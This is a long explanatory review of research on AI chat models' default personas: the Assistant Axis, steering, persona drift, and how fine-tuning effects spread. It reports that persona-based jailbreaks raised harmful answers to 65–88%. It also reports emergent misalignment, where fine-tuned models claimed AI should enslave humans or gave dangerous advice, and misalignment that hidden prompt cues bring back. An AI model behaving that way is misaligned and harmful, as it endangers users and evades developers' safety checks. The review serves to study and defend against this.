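# Does Training a Language Model on One Default Persona Make Later Persona Changes Harder or Riskier?

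## Default personas and the ways a model can leave them

A large language model is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their users meet much the same character each time, one that is polite, knowledgeable, keen to help and open about being an AI. Developers deliberately train this character into the model, and then they and their customers ask the same model to play other roles, such as a maths tutor, a bank's help desk or the villain in a game. It is an open question how the training affects these later roles. It might make them harder for the model to play, or it might leave them easy to play but less safe, if the model learned to behave well only as part of the default character.

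### From predicting text to playing an assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, an optimization procedure adjusts the model until it is good at predicting the next words in books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. The result is called a base model. For *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), a post on Anthropic's research blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah had a base model continue a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. A plausible continuation has to fit what each of them knows and wants, and the same is true for every participant in a forum thread. Marks and colleagues therefore compare a base model to an author who must understand characters in order to write them. They call these characters personas.

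A base model's voice depends on the text it has to continue. If the text is the start of an angry forum post, the model writes the rest of an angry post, and if it is a transcript of a helpful assistant, the model continues as a helpful assistant. Askell and colleagues made a rudimentary chatbot this way in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

Post-training, the second stage, removes the need for the samples. Developers train the model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" so that helpful, accurate replies become more likely and harmful ones less likely. Some developers also write down the character they want. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* describes the company's constitution for Claude as the final authority on how Claude should be and behave. The finished model has a default persona, the one it shows when no prompt assigns it another.

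*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) notes that "persona" has not yet been precisely defined for language models and that researchers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". A workable definition, from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026), is the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona, provided their underlying values stay the same.

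### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues argue that during pre-training a model learns to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. In their account, post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) traces the idea back to Andreas, the pseudonymous writer janus, and Shanahan and colleagues, who had all described language models as simulators of many characters by 2023.

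The formal statement in *The persona selection model* uses the language of probability. Pre-training leaves the model with a distribution over personas, including many hypotheses about the Assistant: perhaps it is helpful, perhaps rude, perhaps manipulative. Each training example, an input x with an output y, then counts as evidence. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight and the others lose it. Written as Bayes' rule:

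P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

Marks and colleagues consider the literal claim that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) only updates the model on evidence somewhat too strong for the data. They still use the idea to predict the effect of a training example with prompt x and response y. Their rule is to ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. For example, a model fine-tuned on archaic bird names later said that the United States has 38 states. People who used those names mostly lived in the 19th century, and the model's other answers also shifted towards that period. The same reasoning applies to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, produces broadly harmful behaviour.

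Some of the best support comes from looking inside models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. For each trait, they looked for a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They found usable directions within the first 0.22% of pre-training. When they added these early directions to the activations of the finished chat model, its answers still moved toward the trait, so post-training cannot have built the traits from nothing. However, the study covered only four traits, and it doesn't show how much of the Assistant's whole character was already present in the base model.

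As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) summarizes the theory, post-training shifts weight toward the assistant persona without eliminating the others. If so, a trained model should still be able to play a pirate when asked, and a strong default should reduce its acting ability only slightly. The theory is less encouraging about safety. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, describes personas as bundles of traits that occur together in the pre-training text, so calling up one trait tends to bring the rest. The traits that come with a villain role are unlikely to include declining dangerous requests. Both effects are predictions, and the theory doesn't include an estimate of how large either should be.

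A reader commenting on *The persona selection model* objected that it explains results after the fact. If insecure code had produced no wider misalignment, its defenders could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs, and counted that as a success too. Marks replied that the code looks egregious, with vulnerabilities inserted for no apparent reason, and that nobody could have made the account fit the opposite result for the bird names. The reader largely accepted the point about the bird names but disputed the one about the code. That seems about right, because the bird result is hard to explain away, while the insecure-code result would have been stronger evidence if someone had predicted it.

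A newer experiment raises a different problem for the persona selection model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about human characters. Whenever someone told a character not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees and dismissive characters began talking about crows. The researchers also ran the experiment with the animals swapped. In ordinary chats afterwards, the Assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. A system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation, usually by the developer who deploys the model) that made the Assistant dismissive reversed this pattern. The persona selection model does not obviously predict this transfer, because third-person stories about humans are not direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, and talking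 about bees on cue is not typical of any recognizable type of person. But quirks transferred more often from characters the Assistant resembled, so the finding counts more against the idea that training acts as evidence about one character than against the idea of personas.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the persona pursues goals. On what they call the shoggoth view, the model has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the character. The router view falls between these two. It holds that post-training might create a simple mechanism that picks whichever persona keeps a user engaged, even if no single persona has that goal. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless probability puzzle and a script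 for poisoning a city's water. The model completed the user's sentence with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants, its base model gave the two results about equally often. Some of the Assistant's preferences therefore show up in text that is supposed to be the user's. This does not decide between the shoggoth and operating system views, because the model itself may have taken on preferences like the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the model writes.

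One commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay argues that heavy reinforcement learning on practical tasks has already moved current models away from pure simulation. In the commenter's view, models can still play any character, but, much like people, they have a central "I" that differs in kind from the characters they play. Such a default could persist more strongly under a new role than it would if it were just a heavily weighted persona in a distribution.

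### Three ways to leave the default

Suppose a company deploys a chat model as a tutor for school pupils. The tutor role is close to the model's default persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured such distances inside several models and found "tutor" among the most assistant-like roles in one model and "pirate" among the least assistant-like in another. Any change away from the default is a persona shift, which can happen to the tutor in three ways.

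The simplest way to move a model out of its default persona is a role prompt, an instruction to act as a given character or profession. For example, a pupil learning fractions might ask an AI tutor to be a pirate, and the tutor then explains them by dividing up doubloons. The change is deliberate, takes effect immediately, and ends when the instruction is removed.

Persona drift happens without such an instruction. For example, another pupil starts with homework, then writes for two hours about panic before exams and having no friends. The tutor gradually becomes a confidant, and by the end it may be agreeing that nobody else understands the pupil. Lu and colleagues found that emotionally vulnerable users and demands that the model reflect on its own workings often trigger drift, whereas coding and how-to questions tend to keep a model in its default persona.

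The company can also fine-tune the tutor on new data to make it livelier. This changes the model itself, so it can affect every pupil, including those who don't want a lively tutor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, with a prompt describing a playful AI mentor, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of the creatures increased under the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

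### Two meanings of "narrow"

Researchers often use the word "narrow" when writing about fine-tuning, and it can describe two properties of the training data. Data is narrow in character when it all shows the same persona, as when a tutor model learns from lessons in every school subject, all in one patient voice. If the tutor instead learns only from algebra lessons, in whatever voices the teachers had, the data is narrow in subject. Training on a default persona is narrow in character and about as broad as possible in subject.

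Much of the evidence on how behaviour spreads concerns training on data from one subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where fine-tuning in one domain changes behaviour in others. It finds that how often a trait appears inside the training domain roughly predicts how often it appears outside, and that this relationship is much the same across model families and sizes. This helps to estimate whether a bad habit learned from algebra data will also appear in answers about history. It leaves open what happens when a model that learned only one voice has to use another, since findings about training on one subject can't be assumed to apply to training on one voice.

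In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the word in another sense, to describe a result of training. They take a behaviour's rate under the prompt used in training and subtract its average rate under other prompts. A goblin habit that appeared in 90% of answers under the training prompt and 20% under other prompts would score 70 points, which counts as fairly narrow generalization.

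### Harder and riskier

A persona shift is harder if role fidelity falls, meaning that the model plays the assigned role less faithfully. It is riskier if harmful or dishonest answers become more common once the model leaves its default. Researchers measure the two differently. For fidelity, Lu and colleagues had a second model label each answer as fully in the role, somewhat in the role or not in it at all. For risk, a common measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. The pirate tutor can come out in any of four ways:

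| | Harmful answers stay rare | Harmful answers rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays the pirate well** | Keeps up the accent, teaches fractions correctly, and declines when a pupil asks how to build a bomb | Keeps up the accent and supplies the bomb instructions |
| **Plays the pirate badly** | Lapses into its usual prose after two lines and declines | Lapses into its usual prose and supplies the instructions anyway |

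Each measure also needs its own comparison. A model that plays a pirate unconvincingly may simply know little about pirates. Showing that the default persona is responsible would require comparing the model with a similar one that had less training on a single character. For risk, the natural comparison is with the same model's answers to the same requests in its ordinary tutor persona.

Some roles make it hard to measure difficulty and risk separately. Zhao and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-4B a set of harmful requests. It accepted none of them without a system prompt, and 76.1% under a malicious prompt that told it to accept. The malicious prompt made the model far riskier, but the model still failed to follow it about a quarter of the time. Each of those refusals counts as both a lapse in the role and a success for safety. An experiment that uses only villainous roles therefore cannot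 show whether a model has trouble with roles in general or only with villainy, so a role that doesn't require harmful behavior, such as talking like a pirate, is a better test.

Making a persona harder to adopt can be useful. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) describes an attempt to make a chosen persona difficult to bring out even when the system prompt explicitly requests it. A tutoring company, for example, might want a model that is bad at playing a manipulative persona.

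The company needs to protect the model's core commitments, the values and limits that a developer wants it to hold in every role, such as honesty and refusing serious harm. Manner can change freely, and that includes the accent, the doubloons and OpenAI's goblins. The stories used in *Story Imprinting* could affect core commitments too. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful character giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The resulting model never gave harmful advice to polite users, but did so in 16% of conversations with rude ones. A company that checked only its tutor's tone, or only its behaviour with polite pupils, would have missed the harmful advice.

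A model's commitments can also conflict with the way researchers score role-play. Claude's constitution, in a passage quoted in *Open problems with Claude's constitution*, forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while it is playing another AI persona. Suppose a pupil sincerely asks the pirate whether there is a real person behind the screen, and the pirate replies, in character, that it is an AI. Lu and colleagues labelled an answer as fully in the role only if it never mentioned being an AI, so this one would be labelled "somewhat" in the role, even though the developer would want the model to give it.

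## How the default persona is represented inside the model

The persona selection model holds that a chat model keeps many personas available and gives most of the weight to one. If so, this should be detectable in the numbers the model computes. Lu and colleagues looked for it in three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They found a direction that separates the default persona from most other characters. Pushing a model along this direction changed how readily it took on other identities and how often it gave harmful answers.

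### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and each layer adds to its values. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations there. After the last layer, the model converts the final numbers into a probability for every possible next token.

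A list of two numbers marks a point on graph paper, and a list of thousands marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space have recognizable meanings. In an example from *Where is the Mind?*, a model is given "Michael Jordan plays" and combines the directions for "Michael" and "Jordan", which activates a third direction for playing basketball. A point's distance along a direction is called its projection, and a large projection on the basketball direction makes "basketball" a likely next word.

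Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it writes, and then observe how the text changes. This is a stronger test than measurement alone, because a direction could correlate with a behaviour without influencing it.

### From 275 roles to a map of personas

With help from Claude Sonnet 4, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, ranging from editors and consultants to jesters, oracles and ghosts. Each role had five system prompts telling the model to act as that character. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role and 330,000 per model.

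For each role, the researchers took the answers that a second model had judged fully in role and averaged the activations across all their tokens. The resulting list of numbers is the role vector. Because the model answered the same questions in every role, the subject matter largely cancels out when two role vectors are compared, and the remaining difference mostly reflects the role.

The researchers analyzed the 275 points, which lie in thousands of dimensions, using principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining spread, and so on. Four of these directions, or components, account for 70% of the variance (the standard measure of spread) in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. If the roles had nothing in common, it would take well over a hundred. The models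 therefore seem to represent characters along a fairly small number of directions.

The first component has a similar meaning in all three models. In Gemma, the engineer, reviewer, planner, detective and evaluator are at one end, and the bohemian, hermit, wind, wraith and bard are at the other. The default persona, measured from activations recorded when the model answered as itself, was at one extreme of this component, beside the evaluators and planners.

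A second map, built from 240 character traits, was similar. Its first component runs roughly from calm, methodical and conscientious traits, which one would expect of an assistant, to edgy, impulsive and mercurial ones.

These maps depend on which roles are included, because principal component analysis describes the spread of the points it is given. A list with many fantastical characters, for example, will tend to produce a component that separates them from office workers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete. The default's position at the extreme is more informative, because the default was not one of the 275 roles.

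### The Assistant Axis

To measure distance from the default directly, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a difference between two averages:

Assistant Axis = mean default activation − mean of the fully role-playing vectors

It points from the average role towards the default persona. An invented example with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model has a default persona and only three roles:

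| Persona (invented) | Average activation | Position along the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Default | (6, 0) | 4.8 |
| Tutor | (5, 1) | 3.4 |
| Ghost | (1, 3) | −1.0 |
| Pirate | (0, 5) | −3.0 |

The three roles average (2, 3), so the axis is (6, 0) − (2, 3) = (4, −3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives a direction of length one, (0.8, −0.6). A persona's position is 0.8 times its first number minus 0.6 times its second. The tutor's position is 4.0 − 0.6 = 3.4, which is close to the default's.

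Steering the pirate two units towards the default adds 2 × (0.8, −0.6) to its activation, which moves it to (1.6, 3.8). Its position along the axis is now −1.0, the same as the ghost's, but its activation still differs from the ghost's, which is (1, 3). The axis shows how far a persona is from the default, and other directions represent the rest of its character. In Qwen, for instance, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the default, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

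In the three main models, the axis and the first principal component point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The researchers recommend using the difference of averages because the first component doesn't always have the same meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, an older model, the default persona was not at either end of that component.

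The axis can also be reproduced with less data. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis. Two independent runs of their own procedure had a similarity of 0.969, so using the smaller sample made almost no difference.

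### Steering toward and away from the default

Lu and colleagues first tested whether the axis affects how willing a model is to take on an identity. They chose 50 roles close to the default, such as accountant and debugger, and asked the model five questions in each role, including what its name was, where it came from and whether it was a large language model. A judge model then sorted the answers by who seemed to be speaking.

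Qwen, Gemma and Llama all claimed new identities more often as researchers steered them further from the default persona. In the debugger role, Qwen gave its name as Qwen without steering. When steered away from the default, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it called itself C-17 and wrote a prayer to a god of code. Qwen tended to invent human lives, and Gemma tended to give itself nonhuman names. Llama was the most likely to take on a new persona, and its new personas were evenly split between human and nonhuman. With extreme steering, the models often wrote mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the role.

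Pushing the models toward the default persona made them more resistant to role-play prompts, according to Anthropic's summary of the work. This is direct evidence that being closer to the default can make another role harder to adopt. However, the experiment measured which identity a model claimed, and a model can play a professional role competently without claiming to be human. In one unsteered answer, Gemma offered a name for its psychologist character and explained in the same reply that it was an AI. The judge's instructions count such an answer as the Assistant speaking, although it might have satisfied a user who wanted help with psychology.

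To measure risk, the researchers used persona-based attacks, which instruct a model to play a character who would willingly answer harmful requests. They took 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and questions, covering 44 categories of harm, from a collection that Shah and colleagues published in 2023. A judge model decided whether each answer was harmful, and it agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

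| Condition, without steering | Harmful answers, range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.5% to 4.5% |
| Question with an attacking persona | 65.3% to 88.5% |

Steering towards the default significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. The refusal rate rose slightly in some models, but most of the improvement came from answers that engaged with the question and redirected it to something harmless. Steering away from the default made the attacks slightly more successful, until the steering was strong enough to degrade the writing.

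Yoo and colleagues found the same lopsided pattern in Qwen with a different persona-based attack, translated into nine languages. Without steering, 51.1% of answers were harmful and clearly useful. A strong push towards the default reduced that share to 22.9%, while a push away from it raised the share to 57.7%. One likely reason for the imbalance is that the attacking persona has already moved the model far from its default, so a further push adds little.

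In the steering experiments, moving a model back along the axis restored some of its safe behaviour while the attacking prompt stayed in place, so the axis is unlikely to be only a by-product of role-play. Lu and colleagues conclude that the default end at least partly encodes the harmless persona. The gap in the table is weaker evidence about personas in general, because the attacking prompts use only villain personas. A model playing a gardener or a bard at the same distance along the axis might still refuse harmful requests.

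### The same direction in base models

Lu and colleagues tested in two ways whether post-training builds the axis or it already exists in the base model.

They first ran the finished Gemma 2 27B's role-play answers through its base model and recorded the activations again. The first three principal components closely matched those of the finished model, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and the default persona was again at one end of the first component. The base model therefore already distinguishes assistant-like text from a bard's. But it was only processing text that the finished model had written, so this doesn't show that the base model would produce such text or that it has a default persona of its own.

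In the second test, the researchers took the axis from finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer what the matching base models wrote. Base models do not follow instructions, so the researchers gave them the start of a sentence to finish, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength. Steering towards the default end made both models write more often as therapists, consultants and other people in supportive or professional jobs. They also mentioned religious or spiritual purposes less often and described themselves as friendly, kind and helpful more often. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

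Lu and colleagues infer that the default persona mainly inherits from helpful, harmless humans in the pre-training text and picks up other associations later, including that of being an AI. This fits the early trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found in OLMo-3. When they compared the stages of post-training, they found that teaching the model to imitate example answers weakened only the direction for impoliteness. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers then weakened the directions for evil and sycophancy, and the final stage of reinforcement learning made little further difference. They describe post-training as adjusting the strength of traits the model already had.

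Changing how strongly a persona is represented can still matter a great deal. In the coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the harmless task even while completing the user's message, and its base model did not. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a replication in open models. Standard post-training corrects a model only on the assistant's words, with the user's words as context, so a preference that appears in the user's turn has spread beyond the text that training targeted.

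These results suggest that post-training makes a model much more likely to adopt personas from one region of the persona space it learned in pre-training, much as the persona selection model predicts. Villainous personas remain in that space, and if post-training has only made them less likely to appear, the right prompt may bring them back.

### How loose is the tether?

Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the default region of persona space. They base this partly on conversations in which models drifted away from the default without being prompted to play a role. The experiments described so far give the claim mixed support.

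Developers train chat models to follow instructions, including requests to play a pirate, so a model that leaves its default persona when asked is working as intended. This is a problem only when the model also abandons its core commitments, which happened in the persona-based attacks but not in the answers to the identity questions. Without steering, Qwen consistently answered those questions as an AI assistant despite the role prompt. Llama often spoke as a human character straight away, but generally admitted to role-playing when asked directly. How strongly a model keeps to its default persona seems to depend on the model and on whether one is looking at identity or harmlessness.

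A single axis can also show how far a model has moved from its default persona without showing how much of that persona remains. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at this more closely in a much smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, each of which tends to have a recognizable meaning. The model answered emotional messages as itself and as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. It also wrote stories about characters who felt the same emotions.

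The model kept much of its default persona in all four roles. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of answers from the default and from every role, including the dog. Another feature, linked to being an AI or a language model, was active in 47% to 98.9% of answers, depending on the role. The characters in the stories had almost none of the default's characteristic features. This suggests that the model is still partly the assistant when it plays a role, but not when it narrates a story.

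Danilov and colleagues also found features that seem to control how immersed the model is in a character. One was active in 4.3% of default answers, at least 97.5% of answers from the janitor, robot and dog, and 45% of answers from the teacher, the role most like the default in style. When they suppressed these features, the model went back to sounding like an assistant attempting a performance. The Assistant Axis may partly measure this immersion, since it contrasts full role-play with its absence. If so, a high reading would mean that the model is not absorbed in a role, but not necessarily that its default persona is secure.

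These findings suggest that a model can move away from the default persona without losing it, but they don't settle whether that is safe. All four roles were harmless, and none of the assistant features that Danilov and colleagues identified concerns refusing harmful requests. The features concern offering help, comforting the user, handling a task and being an AI. A model playing a dog that validates everyone's feelings has kept the assistant's manner, but it could do the same while giving dangerous advice. Other directions matter too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tied broad misalignment in a Qwen model to a small group of directions rather than a single one.

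How firmly a model stays in its default persona may also depend on the language. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen 3 32B. The Spanish axis had a cosine similarity of 0.911 with the English one, but the Swahili axis had only 0.378. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the low Swahili figure, because axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. In languages with less text on the web, the default persona also sat closer to the role-playing end of the English axis. They suggest that the model may therefore be easier to move out of its default persona in these languages, which would fit earlier findings that harmful requests succeed more often in them.

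The model played its roles less faithfully in the languages where its default persona was weaker. It was fully in the role in 82.4% of answers in the best-resourced languages and 37.9% in the least-resourced. Qwen is probably just less fluent in Swahili, which would hurt both its role-play and its safety. Still, the result shows that a model can play roles badly even when its default persona is weak.

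All this evidence comes from fairly old open models. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, and Qwen 3 from April 2025. Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning for their experiments. They note that none of the three was a frontier model and suggest repeating the work on models that reason before answering.

The study also doesn't compare models trained on narrower and broader sets of personas. Its three models differ in how firmly they are tied to the default persona, but they also differ in size, pre-training text and developer, so the cause can't be isolated. A better test would post-train two copies of the same base model, one on a single character and the other on many, with the same topics and amount of data, and then measure both. The single-character copy might sit further out along the axis, and the steering results suggest that it would then have more difficulty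 taking on other identities. Whether it would also be less safe after leaving the default persona is a separate question.

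## How far the effects of training on one character spread

Most experiments on how the effects of training spread use harmful behaviour, because researchers can easily recognize it in situations the training didn't cover. This line of research grew quickly in 2025, after a model that had learned a bad coding habit gave malicious answers to questions about ordinary life.

### Emergent misalignment

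*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and the assistant replied with code that had a security flaw, without warning the user about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice or praised Nazi ideology. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 50%.

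The same flawed code produced no comparable misalignment when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intention matters more than the code. Someone who hides a flaw in a stranger's program is much more likely to be malicious than someone who supplies one for a lesson.

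The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to accept such requests complied but did not become broadly misaligned. Refusal rates therefore don't always reveal broad misalignment. For example, a tutor with emergent misalignment might refuse to explain how to build a bomb but still tell a pupil with a headache to take a dangerous dose of painkillers.

A model evidently doesn't need a trained default persona to develop emergent misalignment. One popular explanation for the effect was that post-training might give a model such a clear picture of good and bad behaviour that it can easily switch between them. To test this, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the insecure code. It became misaligned too, and at a higher rate than the post-trained version. The exact rates are uncertain, because the base model answered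 every question in code, and insecure code is hard to distinguish from a malicious answer.

Harmless training data can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about art, music and literature in which the assistant had odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became somewhat misaligned, whereas similar data with popular tastes had no such effect. They suggest that the model perceives malice in the odd answers. A developer who gives a model an eccentric character may therefore change more than its tastes.

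### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues also developed inoculation prompting to limit the spread. A developer starts each training example with a short system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tunes the model as usual, and then removes the prompt. Their simplest demonstration used correct answers to maths problems, written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits, which carried over to unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

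The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" had much the same effect. It greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on the insecure code, the examples of cheating on tasks, and the odd tastes in art. The models still learned the narrow habits, so the one trained on insecure code continued to write it.

The same answers can have such different effects because the prompt changes what they imply. In the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues use to explain this, insecure code that nobody requested is evidence of a malicious Assistant, but code that the prompt requested is only evidence that the Assistant follows instructions. Tan and colleagues describe the process in terms of training pressure, where fine-tuning changes a model more when the model gave the examples low probability. If the prompt already makes Spanish likely, training has little error to correct, so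 it puts little pressure on the model to answer in Spanish whatever the prompt. The two explanations are compatible, since the first concerns what the examples imply about the character and the second concerns how much the model has to change.

Tan and colleagues ran two tests that support this account. In the first, a placebo prompt that closely resembled a successful one, but did not mention errors in the code, did not reduce misalignment. In the second, they taught a Qwen model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. A prompt that relied on one of these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned it.

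The method therefore depends on the model taking on the bad role during training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out harmful behaviour before fine-tuning, possibly because the model refused. Asking it to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. The paper also cites Wichers and colleagues' finding that prompts that elicit a trait more strongly tend to inoculate against it more effectively. If so, a default persona that makes villains hard to play could make inoculation less effective.

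### Misalignment that returns with the right prompt

Inoculation can leave the unwanted behaviour in the model, where some prompts bring it back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this with each of three common remedies: inoculation, mixing harmful data with benign data, and following harmful training with benign training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

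In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated two Qwen models against five kinds of harmful advice and then tested them with many system prompts. The table compares the results for their smaller model with those from three of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, prompt resembling the training |
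|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful advice with inoculation | 1.2% | 48.1% |

The Qwen result is the least surprising, because that prompt told the model to be malicious. Harmless prompts can have a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against the insecure code and then told it "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The inoculated model gave misaligned answers, but the original model and one trained on secure code did not when given the same prompt.

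Kwon and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's activations just before it began to answer. Prompts brought back more misalignment when they produced activations similar to those during the inoculated training. In the smaller model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, where 1 would mean that both ranked the prompts identically. Similarity in the prompts' wording and meaning had a correlation of only 0.67. The experiment helps explain why a developer can't find every dangerous prompt by looking for words like "evil", though it doesn't show that the activations cause the behaviour.

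Further training can reduce the problem. After training on 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat, Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time when a prompt asked for an answer in the form of code. The rate of misalignment also depends on which model wrote the training answers. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the original inoculation prompt brought back misalignment in about 22% of GPT-4.1's answers when another model had written the training data, and in about 12% when GPT-4.1 had written it.

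Dubiński and colleagues conclude that models can learn "conditional personas", which appear only when a prompt contains the right cue. A trait can therefore appear across every subject under one prompt and seem absent under another. A test that changes only the subject will miss some of this variation between prompts.

### Predicting the spread from one subject to another

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the spread between subjects more precisely. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training changes) on one of two personas. The unsafe persona gave dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports, and the sycophantic persona agreed with users' mistaken beliefs about either law or medicine. They then tested each model on its training subject and on others, such as cooking, home repairs and finance. They also varied the training settings, so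 that some models barely learned the persona and others showed it in almost every answer.

The percentages inside and outside the training subject followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the share of answers that show the persona in the training subject, and p_out is the share in another subject. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 16% becomes −1. This stretches the ends of the scale, so a move from 95% to 99% counts as a larger change than a move from 50% to 54%. The slope β measures how quickly the persona spreads as it grows stronger in the training subject, and the intercept α sets the overall level.

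Suppose a model gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, and a developer wants to know how often it will give unsafe advice about DIY. Mukherjee and colleagues found a slope of 0.63 between these subjects when they trained only the model's first three layers. With an invented intercept of −0.5, the calculation is:

−0.5 + 0.63 × 1 = 0.13

About 55% of a bell curve lies below 0.13, so the predicted rate of unsafe DIY answers is 55%. When the researchers trained only the last three layers, the slope was 0.37. With the same invented intercept, the result is −0.13, which gives a predicted rate of about 45%. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting points.

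| Unsafe medical answers | Predicted unsafe DIY answers, first layers trained (β = 0.63, assumed α = −0.5) | Predicted unsafe DIY answers, last layers trained (β = 0.37, assumed α = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
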